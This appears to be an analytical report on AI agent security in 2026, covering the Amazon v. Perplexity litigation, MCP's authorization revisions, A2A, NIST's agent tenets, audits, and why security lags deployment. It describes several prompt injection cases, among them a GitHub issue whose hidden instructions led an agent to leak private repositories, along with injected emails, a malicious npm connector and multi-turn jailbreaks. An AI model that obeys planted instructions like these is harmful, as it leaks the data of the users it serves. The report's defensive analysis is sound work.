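On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the ruling depended on how Comet works. The browser on the user's computer connects to Amazon, while the agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers and that the agent is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2026). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

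The ruling leaves open whether an agent has to identify itself. The judges limited their ruling to the facts before them, and the same reasoning might not protect an agent that runs on its operator's machines and contacts the shop from there. Mondaq suggests site owners may now have to rely on their terms of service and technical blocks instead of the hacking law.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another request from Amazon to stop Comet (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In the latest ruling, the trial judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon try to prove its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026).

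### Objections to making agents identify themselves

Identification can reduce users' privacy. A person can look at coats without telling the shop who she is. If her agent attached a personal credential to every request, the shop could link all her visits, and several shops could combine their records. A key shared by all of an operator's users avoids most of this, because the shop learns only that someone is using, for example, ChatGPT Agent. Her agent need not present her own credential until checkout, when the shop needs her name and address anyway. A shared key protects users less when the operator is small. If a firm with three employees runs its own agent, its signature nearly identifies the user.

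The more serious objection is that a shop able to recognise agents can also shut out the ones it dislikes. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and wants the right to refuse them. One of its complaints about Muse is that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, though customers may not mind missing those. The Ninth Circuit gave some weight to customers' interests when it wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity.

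Supporters of signing can reply that sites already block visitors they suspect of being bots, and that this guesswork also blocks some people and well-behaved agents. A signature would let sites admit those agents. The draft also needs no central authority, since any operator with a domain can publish a key. But sites don't have to accept that key. If large sites admit only a short list of known operators, a volunteer's open-source agent will be blocked even if it signs correctly.

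That leaves operators with little incentive to sign. A shop that doesn't want agents can easily block one that identifies itself, but may let in one that looks like Chrome. Shops could change this by offering signed agents benefits such as fewer CAPTCHAs or a faster checkout. But Amazon is the shop other developers most want to reach, and its treatment of Muse gives them little reason to expect such an offer.

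## Protocols and standards: which exist and how established they are

The mail-order company can already choose among published protocols, login standards, risk frameworks and audits, though the draft for signing agents' requests is unfinished. The common complaint that agents have no established security protocols at all is therefore too sweeping. But these options do different jobs, so the supplier of the customer database could truthfully claim to follow several of them and still leave the records open to anyone.

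### Four kinds of document and four criteria

A communication protocol sets the format and order of messages so that programs from different developers can work together. MCP lets the support agent list and call the supplier's tools, even with no security in place.

The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are a security profile of OAuth, which allows many kinds of login. A security profile selects options from broader standards and fixes them for one use. The MCP specification describes its rules as a "selected subset" of existing standards.

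A management framework helps an organisation find its risks, assign responsibility for them and review the results. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is one example. It leaves technical choices, such as how an agent logs in, to the organisation.

A certification means an outside auditor has confirmed that an organisation meets a standard. It covers only what the auditor examined, which may not include the agent.

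Whether a security standard is "established" depends on the test. Four criteria seem reasonable:

1. The specification is stable enough that a builder won't have to redo the work within a year.
2. Security is a requirement and not an option.
3. A conformance test lets someone other than the builder check the result.
4. Many deployed systems use the standard, and use it correctly.

No standards body has adopted this list, and it suits protocols and profiles better than frameworks. The encryption behind secure websites would do well on all four criteria. Its current version dates from 2018, browsers warn users when it is missing or broken, anyone can test a site, and most web traffic relies on it.

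### How MCP's access rules changed

The first Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification left authentication and authorization out of the core and included an invitation for developers to help design them. Four revisions followed in less than 21 months.

| Version | Days since the previous one | Main change to access rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | – | No authentication or authorization in the core |
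| 26 March 2025 | 141 | Optional authorization, based on OAuth 2.1, with dynamic client registration recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | 84 | Servers must check that a token was meant for them |
| 25 November 2025 | 160 | A new preferred way for clients to register, with dynamic registration kept as a fallback |
| 28 July 2026 | 245 | Clients must check which authorization server answered, and dynamic registration is deprecated |

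The June 2025 change is called an audience check. Suppose the courier and the database supplier both run MCP servers and use the same login provider. Without the check, a token issued for the courier's server might also work on the database server, so a dishonest courier could reuse it there. Under the June rules, the client names the server it will use when it requests a token. The login provider then issues a token for that server only, and any other server must reject it.

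The audience check depends on the authorization server including the intended server's name in the token. Clients must supply that name, but the authorization server may ignore it, in which case the token may not name any server. The check also wouldn't have stopped the Drift theft, because the thief used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce. MCP still uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them.

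In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol's maintainers added a new recommended way to identify clients, called Client ID Metadata Documents (*Key Changes*, 2025). The client's maker publishes a small file at a web address it controls, and that address becomes the client's identifier. The file contains the identifier, the client's name and its permitted redirect addresses. When a login starts, the authorization server fetches the file, checks that the identifier matches the web address exactly, and rejects any redirect address that isn't listed.

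The new method addresses the loose registration that Zhou and colleagues found on almost every server they tested, because a stranger can't add an address to a file on someone else's site. A stranger can still publish a separate file containing a reassuring name, so the user needs to see the domain on the consent page. A malicious program on the user's laptop could also present the genuine client's identifier and wait for the result at the local redirect address. The method adds one new risk, which the Model Context Protocol specification acknowledges. Because the authorization server has to fetch an address that a stranger supplied, an attacker could point it at machines inside the operator's private network.

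The July 2026 version addresses an attack on clients that use several authorization servers, in which a malicious server can trick the client into sending it a code that belongs to another login. The client must now record which authorization server it expects before it opens the browser, and stop if the response names a different one. But authorization servers only "should" include their name in the response. If a server has never advertised that it does so and sends no name, the client continues without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version.

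The same release removed sessions from the protocol, so servers now handle each request independently. Huang and colleagues had recommended tying each session to a verified caller. A server that follows the new version has to verify the caller on every request instead, by checking the token sent with it. According to the Model Context Protocol list of changes, clients should also send their name with each request, but this doesn't verify who they are because any program can send any name.

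Requests to remote servers must now include a header naming the tool they call. This lets a company's gateway block calls to a tool such as `update_customer` without reading the rest of the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server must reject requests whose header and contents don't match, because an attacker could otherwise name a harmless tool in the header and call a different one.

### Is authorization mandatory?

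Authorization is "OPTIONAL" in both the March 2025 and July 2026 versions of the Model Context Protocol. Zhou and colleagues write that the March 2025 version introduced OAuth 2.1 as the "mandatory framework" for logins over web connections, but that version requires OAuth 2.1 only from implementations that offer authorization. Even remote servers that offer authorization "should" follow the OAuth rules but don't have to.

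Under these rules, a remote server that is open to everyone conforms to the authorization specification, while one that requires a static key departs from a recommendation. A server that offers an OAuth login but does not enforce PKCE breaks a mandatory rule, even though it is harder to abuse than the open one. A supplier can therefore say that its server "conforms to MCP" without telling the mail-order company who can read the customer records.

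There are decent reasons to leave authorization optional. Some servers have nothing private to protect, and the protocol can't detect which tools expose private data, so a rule that applied only to sensitive servers would depend on each operator's judgement. But a specification could require operators to declare that a remote server is public, which would at least distinguish deliberately open servers from oversights such as the exposed customer database that Zhou and colleagues found.

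The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also provides little means for a client to check whether a server is trustworthy. The MCP group that discusses authorization leaves the identity and origin of servers to other groups. The support agent may therefore log in successfully to a server run by an attacker.

### MCP's stability, tests and actual use

MCP started out unstable but is becoming more stable. Dynamic client registration was recommended in March 2025 and deprecated in July 2026, so developers who followed the original advice had about 16 months before they needed to plan a replacement. A new policy keeps deprecated features in the specification for at least twelve months, so dynamic registration should remain until at least late July 2027. The July 2026 release also removed sessions outright, so developers who relied on them did not get this notice period.

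Deployed software also lags behind the specification. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November version. The live tests published in May may therefore reflect how developers applied older rules more than the quality of the latest ones.

MCP has a conformance test. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* describes how the project uses it to grade the official software kits for building clients and servers. A kit in the top tier must pass every applicable test and fix critical bugs, including serious vulnerabilities, within seven days. The middle tier requires an 80% pass rate and allows six months to add new features. The lowest tier has no minimum pass rate. The pass rates exclude tests that are pending, skipped or under dispute.

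The test suite should now keep up with the specification better. Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* requires a test scenario before a change to the protocol's visible behaviour can become final. The proposer must match each "must" and "should" to a check, or document why there is none.

Security can trail far behind the rest of the protocol, as it does in the official PHP software development kit (SDK). Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports an August 2026 audit in which the SDK's server part passed all 67 tests, while its client part passed 10 of 50. The client failed 38 of the 39 authorization scenarios that counted towards its score. The SDK's maintainers had listed these failures in advance and plan to fix them. A failure doesn't always mean a security hole, since the client may just be unable to log in. But a developer whose agent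 can't log in to a protected server may be tempted to remove the server's login requirement or use a static key.

These grades apply to the kits, not to deployed servers. The supplier could build its database server with a top-tier kit and leave authorization switched off without changing the kit's grade.

MCP's strongest point is adoption. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index support MCP. The tests of live servers showed that correct use is much rarer.

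### Agent2Agent

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. It connects agents to other agents, whereas MCP connects them to tools. Suppose the support agent has to find out why a parcel is late, and the courier has its own agent. The support agent first reads the courier's agent card, a file that lists what the courier's agent can do, and then sends that agent a task. The courier's agent may request more details before it returns a result.

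The support agent has less control here than when it calls a tool, because the other agent chooses its own steps. The result is also text from outside the company, so it could contain a prompt injection even if both agents are authenticated.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares A2A with MCP and two less familiar protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). A2A agents authenticate each other using OAuth 2.0 and signed tokens. This is a sound basis for security, but an operator still has to require a valid token and limit what its holder can do.

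The study, by researchers at the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, identifies twelve protocol-level risks and rates their likelihood and impact when developers create, operate and update a system. The ratings are expert judgements that can help a designer decide what to examine first, but they don't measure how often A2A deployments go wrong.

The paper's only experiment is on MCP. A host can connect to several MCP servers at once, and two of them may offer a tool with the same name. MCP has no mandatory check that ties a tool to its provider, so the host can run the wrong one. For example, if a second server also offered `find_customer`, the support agent's request might go there, with a customer's email address in it. Anbiaee and colleagues measured how often hosts ran the wrong tool under several rules they might use to choose between tools.

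Good design doesn't make a protocol established, and Anbiaee and colleagues found that studies of both Agora and ANP lacked rigorous security assessments and tests against attackers. Agora is designed for agents that cooperate and doesn't define what an attacker might do. ANP puts identity and encrypted communication in its lowest layer, a design that looks safer than MCP's optional authorization.

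A2A is more established than either, though still far behind MCP in adoption. Six of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index supported it, but this does not show that they used it securely. Anbiaee and colleagues chose A2A and three other protocols partly for their maturity, and say that these had begun to see practical use.

### The login standards underneath

Much of the work on agent authorization happens in general standards bodies. The July 2026 version of MCP's authorization rules is based on six published standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), two IETF drafts, and two documents from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in across websites.

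The two IETF drafts matter most because OAuth 2.1 is the basis of the whole login and Client ID Metadata Documents is the preferred way to register clients. IETF drafts can change, and they expire after six months unless someone renews them. The Model Context Protocol specification cites two versions of the OAuth 2.1 draft, draft 13 in most places and draft 14 in its rules on refresh tokens.

Although OAuth 2.1 is still a draft, developers have years of experience with most of its parts. It mainly combines OAuth 2.0, which the IETF published in 2012, with later security advice, such as using PKCE. The registration draft is less established, and MCP cites its first numbered version.

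The OpenID Foundation's standards help a client find an authorization server's login details. But some authorization servers that followed OpenID's registration rules refused the local redirect addresses that desktop programs use. Since July 2026, a client that uses dynamic registration must state in one field what kind of application it is, so that the server can apply the right rule.

The ten standards in MCP's profile do not include a useful one, the IETF's 2020 extension for delegation. A supplier can add it, but a client from another maker may not be able to request a delegation token. The profile therefore specifies how a client gets a token for a server, but not how the token should record who is acting for whom.

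An optional MCP extension called Enterprise Managed Authorization gives companies more central control. A company can use its own login system to control which servers its employees' clients may use, so Dana doesn't have to judge each connection on a consent page. This is closer to what the mail-order company needs, but it only works where the client, the server and the login system all support it.

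### NIST's programme for agents

NIST is trying to fill some of these gaps. In early 2026 it asked companies and researchers for information about agent security. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols, and NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization.

In response to the request for information, Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026). Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a public database of AI vulnerabilities, similar to the CVE catalogue for ordinary software.

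Princeton researchers called for standard ways to measure reliability and argued that critical infrastructure needs success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. If the support agent handled 1,000 emails a day, it would fail once a day at 99.9% and once every 100 days at 99.999%. Requiring such a rate in guidance won't be useful until people agree on what counts as a failure and how to test for it.

Anthropic and Microsoft both said that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm. If the support agent misreads an instruction and overwrites a thousand addresses, nobody has broken in and every login is valid. The company has still lost control of its data and needs to know whom to tell and what to shut down.

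The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. On 27 October NIST published ten design principles based partly on them. NIST now writes "SI" (for "super intelligence") instead of "AI" because of a September executive order, so the project's title refers to "SI agents".

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It will next build demonstrations for companies and consumers using commercial products, and finally produce a practice guide with example systems and instructions for building them. Biometric Update gives no publication date. The guide could save the mail-order company a lot of work by showing which existing standards fit together, but it would not oblige the supplier to follow them. The number of responses shows how much interest there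 is, but not whether the respondents agree.

A separate NIST project concerns what to do after an agent causes harm. *AI incident response*, a set of NIST workshop slides, outlines plans to update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems and to produce recommendations for misuse and malfunctions, especially those that threaten national security or public safety. A support agent overwriting a thousand addresses would be a malfunction, but probably too small to be a priority.

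Press articles sometimes make this work sound more settled than it is. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece of 3 December, criticises a NIST "playbook" for leaving victims exposed. The workshop slides only set out a plan, which a company couldn't use as a response procedure.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 certify

When the mail-order company asks its supplier about security, the supplier may send an audit report or a certificate instead of a technical answer. Two common examples are a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

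A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, not a certificate. It is based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and controls, and the accountant examines them. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often several months.

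A Type 2 report can be good evidence that the supplier removes former employees' accounts and reviews changes to its software. But the supplier decides which system the report describes, so the accountant may not have examined the MCP server if the supplier left it out or added it after the audit period. The criteria also don't prescribe a test for prompt injection, and the report may assume that the customer sets suitable permissions.

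ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires an AI policy, clear responsibilities, assessments of risks and impacts, internal audits and regular improvement. An accredited body can certify that an organisation's management system meets these requirements.

Certification shows the mail-order company that the supplier has a process for thinking about AI risks, but not that any particular agent is safe. A certified supplier could assess the risk that `find_customer` returns fifty records, document it properly and accept it. The certificate would remain valid even though an email containing injected instructions could still extract fifty addresses.

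These audits are still useful because many problems in deployed agents are ordinary lapses, such as forgotten servers and keys that never expire, and a regularly audited supplier is more likely to catch them. The mail-order company should ask whether the audit covered the MCP server and the agent platform, which period it covered, and which controls it leaves to the customer. The company needs separate test results to judge how well the agent resists attack.

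### The standards against the four criteria

None of the main candidates meets all four criteria for agents. Protocols do exist, so the original complaint is literally wrong, but it is right in the narrower sense that no widely used agent protocol both requires security and has a good record in practice.

| Standard | Stable specification | Security required | Conformance test | Wide correct use |
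|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, with its authorization rules | Partly: five versions in under 21 months, now with a twelve-month deprecation policy | No, authorization is optional | Yes for software kits, but the grades don't cover deployed servers | Wide use, often incorrect |
| A2A | In early practical use | Uses OAuth 2.0, but enforcement depends on the operator | The project publishes a compatibility test for software | Supported by 6 of 30 indexed products, correct use unknown |
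| OAuth 2.1 and Client ID Metadata Documents | No, both are drafts, though most of OAuth 2.1 is familiar | Yes, for those who adopt them | Partly, through MCP's tests | Many MCP logins fall short |
| NIST practice guide on agent identity | Not yet published | Voluntary | None yet | Not yet available |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Requires a process for managing AI risks, not specific agent controls | Audit of the organisation | A certificate doesn't measure how agents perform |
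| SOC 2 | Yes | Requires security controls for the system the supplier describes | Examination by an independent accountant | Common among service companies, but an agent may be out of scope |

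## Why security lags behind deployment

Many of the login checks missing from MCP servers are older than MCP. OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012 and PKCE from 2015, so developers who left these checks out in 2025 and 2026 could have used existing solutions. Prompt injection, however, still has no complete remedy. No single explanation of why agents' security lags behind their deployment covers both problems.

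### How large the lag is

McKinsey's 2025 figure of 62% at least experimenting with agents combines the 23% who were already scaling them beyond trials with the 39% who were experimenting, according to The Montana Standard.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on McKinsey's next survey, of 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026. The share of organisations scaling agents had risen from 27% to 40% among those with annual revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at about 22% among smaller ones. The share of large organisations with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%, so most of the growth probably came from companies that were already trying agents out. Companies that are scaling agents tend to do so in only a few departments. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing.

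The best-known readiness figure comes from Cisco, which sells networking and security products. When it announced its *State of AI Security 2026*, Cisco wrote that 83% of the organisations it surveyed had planned to deploy agents, but only 29% felt truly ready to do so securely. The announcement doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the question.

An earlier and better documented Cisco survey (Cisco, 2025) questioned 8,000 senior leaders responsible for AI strategy at organisations with more than 500 employees. Again, 83% planned to deploy agents, and 31% said they were fully equipped to control and secure them. The 29% figure also appears in this survey, but there it is the share that had integrated AI into their security and identity systems. Reported readiness depends a good deal on the question asked. In a separate Cisco survey, 45% felt they had the staff and expertise for thorough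 AI security assessments.

With 83% of organisations planning to deploy agents and 31% equipped to secure them, between 52% and 69% had plans but weren't equipped. The share is 52% if every equipped organisation also planned to deploy agents, and 69% if the 17% without plans were all equipped. Both figures describe plans, and a company may buy the protection it lacks before it launches anything. CXM's *Cisco Security Updates Address ‘Top Barrier’ to AI Agent Adoption* reports that 95% of enterprises have yet to move agents into production and that security questions have held many back. The 95% figure is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's unless the two use very different definitions, but the article still indicates that some unready companies wait.

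Subtracting Cisco's readiness figure from McKinsey's adoption figure would be an even worse way to measure the gap. McKinsey asked people at companies of all sizes what they use now, while Cisco asked leaders of larger organisations what they planned and how prepared they felt. A company with one well-contained agent might truthfully tell Cisco that it isn't "fully equipped". Measuring the gap would require asking the same companies which agents they run and which controls protect each one. Scans of live servers show that security lags behind deployment, but these surveys can't establish by how much.

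### Five explanations

Each of the usual explanations can be put as a short argument.

1. Speed: Companies release agents before anyone has reviewed them properly, and a review would have caught many of their flaws. Deployed agents therefore have flaws that their makers could have avoided.
2. Defaults: Developers tend to keep the settings that their software and hosting services start with, and many of these settings are open. Weak settings therefore spread without anyone deciding on them.
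3. Split responsibility: An agent's security depends on the model maker, the agent builder, the tool provider and the customer. Each controls part of the system and bears part of any loss, so each does less than a single company running everything would do.
4. Outdated access systems: Companies grant access in advance, either to people, who use judgement, or to programs, which follow fixed code. An agent fits neither description, so the rights a company gives it tend to be too broad or too narrow.
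5. The model's weakness: A language model can't reliably separate instructions from data. Some attacks will therefore succeed however carefully a company builds its agent.

### Speed, and what server turnover shows

Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of the 30 agents in their index were released or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025. These dates don't show that anyone skipped a review, and Cisco says only that organisations in a hurry "may have bypassed" their usual security vetting.

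Zhou and colleagues, who have more direct evidence, think many developers built only the login that programs need to connect and left the security checks unfinished, partly because the MCP specification was changing so fast. Those changes probably explain why some of the newer checks are unfinished. They are a weaker excuse for PKCE, which most of the tested servers didn't enforce even though it had been in MCP's rules for 14 months when the study appeared.

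Padilla also takes the loss of 193 of 464 servers within three days as a sign of haste, and compares the pace of deployment to a weekend project. But if developers were rapidly replacing servers, new ones should have appeared about as fast as old ones vanished. The second scan confirmed 296 servers, including only 25 that were not in the first. The number of MCP servers on the internet probably didn't fall by more than a third in three days. More likely, people switched off demonstrations, some hosting services put idle servers to sleep, or the scan missed servers that were still running.

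The servers that looked most dangerous were less likely to disappear. Padilla's software rated 41 of the 464 servers as critical, and nine of those (22%) disappeared, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). The turnover therefore looks more like many harmless experiments ending than a sign of haste, and most of the critical servers remained.

The companies moving fastest report more security work, which is a better objection to the speed explanation. Tinkoff and colleagues define "high performers" as the 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and call its value significant. In most departments, these companies are more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents. They are also much more likely to be working on the risk of unauthorized or unintended actions. Cisco's *AI Readiness Index* shows a similar pattern. Among the best-prepared 13% of organisations,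 96% planned to deploy agents and 75% said they were fully equipped to secure them, compared with about 24% of the rest who said they were fully equipped.

These answers don't prove that fast companies are safer. McKinsey's group has only 92 respondents, and a company with many agents has more risks to work on. Both groups were also picked for being well run. But if speed alone caused poor security, the fastest companies should have looked worse than they did. Speed probably does most harm where a company releases agents faster than its staff can review them.

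### Defaults that leave the door open

Padilla describes how easily a developer can publish an open server. Hosting services such as Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces give each server a public web address without requiring a login. Unless the developer adds authentication to the server itself, anyone on the internet can call its tools.

According to Zhou and colleagues, common OAuth login products have dynamic client registration built in, and developers often turn it on without restricting redirect addresses.

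The mistakes look more like the result of developers copying a shared default than of developers rushing. Haste should produce many kinds of mistakes, but almost all the tested servers accepted any redirect address from a stranger, while few accepted a login code twice or had a weak state value. Only servers that offered dynamic registration could be tested, but they could still have restricted the addresses.

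But developers can change the defaults. In the wider count, about 59% of servers required a token, a key or an OAuth login, so many developers had added some authentication. One likely reason suppliers ship products with open settings is that these products are easier to try out. The supplier gains from every new user but bears only part of the loss from a leak.

### Who pays when responsibility is split

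Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* describes an attack through an MCP server for GitHub. Someone hid instructions in an issue, which is a report or request posted on a software project's page. An agent read the issue through the server, followed the instructions and leaked data from private repositories.

Several parties could have prevented or limited this, and each could reasonably hold the others responsible. The model maker could have trained the model to resist better, and the agent's builder could have stopped it from using private data after reading a stranger's text. The server's provider could have separated public from private material, and the user could have granted access to fewer repositories.

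The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that security often fails because the party able to protect a system doesn't suffer when it breaks. One of his examples was disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden usually fell on the customer, and banks there grew careless. American banks had less fraud even though they spent less on security.

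The same reasoning applies to the supplier of the mail-order company's database server. Let *c* be the yearly cost of a control, *d* the amount by which it lowers the yearly probability of a breach, *L* the total loss from a breach, and *s* the share of that loss that the supplier bears. The control is worth having for everyone together if *c* < *dL*, but it pays for the supplier only if

*c* < *s* × *d* × *L*

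Suppose a proper login costs $20,000 a year to run and cuts the yearly probability of a leak from 6% to 1%, and a leak would cost everyone involved a total of $1 million. The login prevents an expected loss of $50,000 a year, which is more than it costs. But if the supplier pays for the login and bears only 30% of the loss, it saves just $15,000 a year and is better off without the login. The supplier would have to bear more than 40% of the loss to gain from adding it.

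The mail-order company could offer to pay more for a safer server, but it would first need to know which server is safer. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. They won't pay extra for a good product they can't recognise, so sellers have little reason to offer one. Anderson applied this argument to security products. It also fits agents well, because the public documents for products in the AI Agent Index leave most of the safety fields empty, and an audit report may not cover the server.

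Nearly all of the 650 chief information security officers surveyed for Cisco's *Splunk Report* (2026) said they were responsible for AI governance and risk. This is decent evidence that someone at the customer is in charge, though the security chiefs were describing their own jobs. But a security chief at the mail-order company can't switch on a login at the supplier. The Drift theft showed the same problem. After a break-in at Salesloft, its customers had to replace their own exposed passwords and keys.

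If suppliers were liable for every loss, a customer might give its agent far too much access, knowing that the supplier would pay. A common answer in the economics of law is to make whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply pay for it. That would be the supplier when a login is missing, and usually the customer when an agent has permissions it doesn't need. Liability for prompt injection is harder to assign, because the model maker can make attacks rarer and the builder can limit their effects, but neither can rule them out. Anderson's evidence comes from banking, so it supports the logic of the argument but doesn't show how much liability would improve agent security.

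### Access systems made for people and fixed programs

Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security vendor Netskope distributes, argues that most security systems date from a time when "humans were the only actors, processes were deterministic". The report is based on a survey of 1,253 people, but this historical claim is not a survey result.

It is also an exaggeration. The mail-order company's nightly import has always run without a human, under its own account, and OAuth exists to let programs act on people's behalf.

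A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. The company can list which records the import program needs, but not which ones the support agent needs, because the agent's next task depends on the next email. Dana has broad rights too, but the company relies on her judgement not to send fifty addresses to a stranger, and an agent with the same rights may lack that judgement.

Older access systems may make it hard for a careful company to choose the right limits, but they don't explain why so few organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey relied on an agent's own permissions to determine its access. A company with an older system can still create an account that can't issue refunds. If outdated systems were the main cause, excessive rights should be much more common among general-purpose agents than among agents with one narrow job, whereas neglect should produce them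 in both.

### The part without a finished fix

The contests and adaptive tests of 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that determined attackers can still get a model to follow planted text. Long conversations give them more chances. Help Net Security reports that Cisco tested eight open-weight models with attacks spread over several messages, and that the highest success rate was 92%. The tests included jailbreaks by the user as well as prompt injection.

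The best models now resist prompt injection far better than that, so a company that picked a weak one can't excuse its choice by saying the problem remains unsolved. The amount of damage an attack does depends on the agent's tools and permissions.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose every company had unlimited time to review its agents before release. The explanations predict different results.

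| Explanation | Missing logins | Excessive access | Prompt injection | With unlimited review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Explains some | Explains some | Explains missing safeguards, not the model's weakness | The flaws should mostly disappear |
| Defaults | Explains many | Explains some | Explains little | The flaws should mostly disappear, if reviewers change the settings |
| Split responsibility | Explains some | Explains some | Explains weak safeguards between firms | Flaws should remain in systems the reviewer can't inspect or change |
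| Outdated access systems | Explains little | Explains some | Explains part of the damage | The problem should shrink but not disappear |
| The model's weakness | Explains nothing | Explains nothing | Explains why attacks work | Attacks should still succeed sometimes |

A server can reject a request without a valid token before any model is involved, and developers have known how to do that for years, so the model's weakness can't explain missing authentication. The login flaws may not be specific to agents, since ordinary OAuth providers often leave gaps too. Defaults and poor incentives seem to explain them best. Prompt injection does stem from the model's weakness, and it would persist even if reviewers had unlimited time.

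The July 2026 version of MCP deprecates dynamic client registration, which makes it possible to test how much defaults contribute to the security lag. If they matter as much as the pattern of flaws suggests, fewer servers should accept strangers' redirect addresses once software kits move to its replacement, even if companies keep releasing agents just as fast. If new servers still have as many login flaws of other kinds, speed or incentives would look more important.

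### Is this just how new technology starts?

Security arguably lagged behind deployment in earlier technologies too. In early 2017, attackers wiped tens of thousands of MongoDB databases left on the internet without a password, and demanded ransoms. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other connected devices, mainly by trying a short list of factory passwords. Padilla compares MCP with the early years of npm, the main collection of shared JavaScript code, which also grew quickly through packages by single authors with little security review.

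Poor security readiness isn't limited to agents. BetaNews' *Cybersecurity readiness stays low as AI attacks increase* reports that Cisco rated only 4% of organisations as "mature" in cybersecurity generally. Leaving out a control is also sometimes sensible. Most of the open MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, and an empty test server has nothing for a login to protect. Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, told Help Net Security that a company just starting to use language models doesn't need detailed tracing of agents.

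The companies that publish alarming figures about AI security often sell security products. Cisco used its 83% and 29% figures to advertise a webinar, *Unpacking the State of AI Security in 2026*, in April. A few weeks earlier, Cisco (2026) had launched products to discover agents, manage their identities and control their use of MCP. The figures may still be accurate, but a company that sells security products has little reason to ask questions that would make customers look well prepared.

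These earlier problems didn't go away by themselves, and the measures to address them came after a great deal of damage. In late 2017, after the attacks, MongoDB changed its defaults so that a new database accepts connections only from its own machine unless the operator changes the setting. Britain banned shared default passwords on consumer devices in 2024, almost eight years after Mirai.

Agents also have weaknesses that those products didn't. An attacker had to connect to a camera to take it over, so a firewall gave some protection. But the support agent reads strangers' emails as part of its job, even behind a firewall. An attacker who hijacked a camera could flood websites with traffic or spy on a room, but one who hijacks an agent can use every system its owner has connected it to. Agents also face older dangers. Help Net Security describes an npm package that posed as an email connector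 for agents and secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker.

The comparison with databases and cameras therefore works well for missing logins, which a supplier can largely fix by changing its product's default settings, but poorly for prompt injection, which no default setting can eliminate.

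## Proposed controls and the evidence for them

Much of the security advice published for agents in 2026 is about limiting what a misled agent can do. The mail-order company can control which records its model can access, where replies go and what gets logged, even though it can't make the model immune to instructions injected through emails.

### NIST's ten tenets

On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles for systems that identify AI agents and control their access, in the blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al.). According to Biometric Update's summary, the principles address five problems.

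- **Nobody can tell who acted.** Every agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
- **Agents have too much access for too long.** Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable.
- **Planted text can turn into an action.** What an agent may do should stay separate from what it decides to try, so that a request from the model never counts as permission.
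- **Some steps are too serious to leave to an agent.** People should step in when the stakes rise.
- **Records can be missing or false.** A log that the agent can't alter, and that reveals tampering, should record its actions.

NIST intends organisations to combine the tenets. Its remedy for a confused deputy combines delegation, least privilege, separate policies and access decisions made by fixed rules. For the support agent, delegation from Dana isn't enough because her rights are broad, and a narrower permission achieves little unless something other than the model enforces it.

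NIST admits that current standards still fall short of the tenets, and its earlier post *Back to the Future*, published in August, gives some idea of where. Companies can already issue short-lived tokens that work for one service and a narrow purpose. Ways to pass ever-narrower authority along a chain of agents are still in development, as are credentials that tie a consumer's agent to its user. There may be no standards for human approval.

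### Whom the guidance makes responsible

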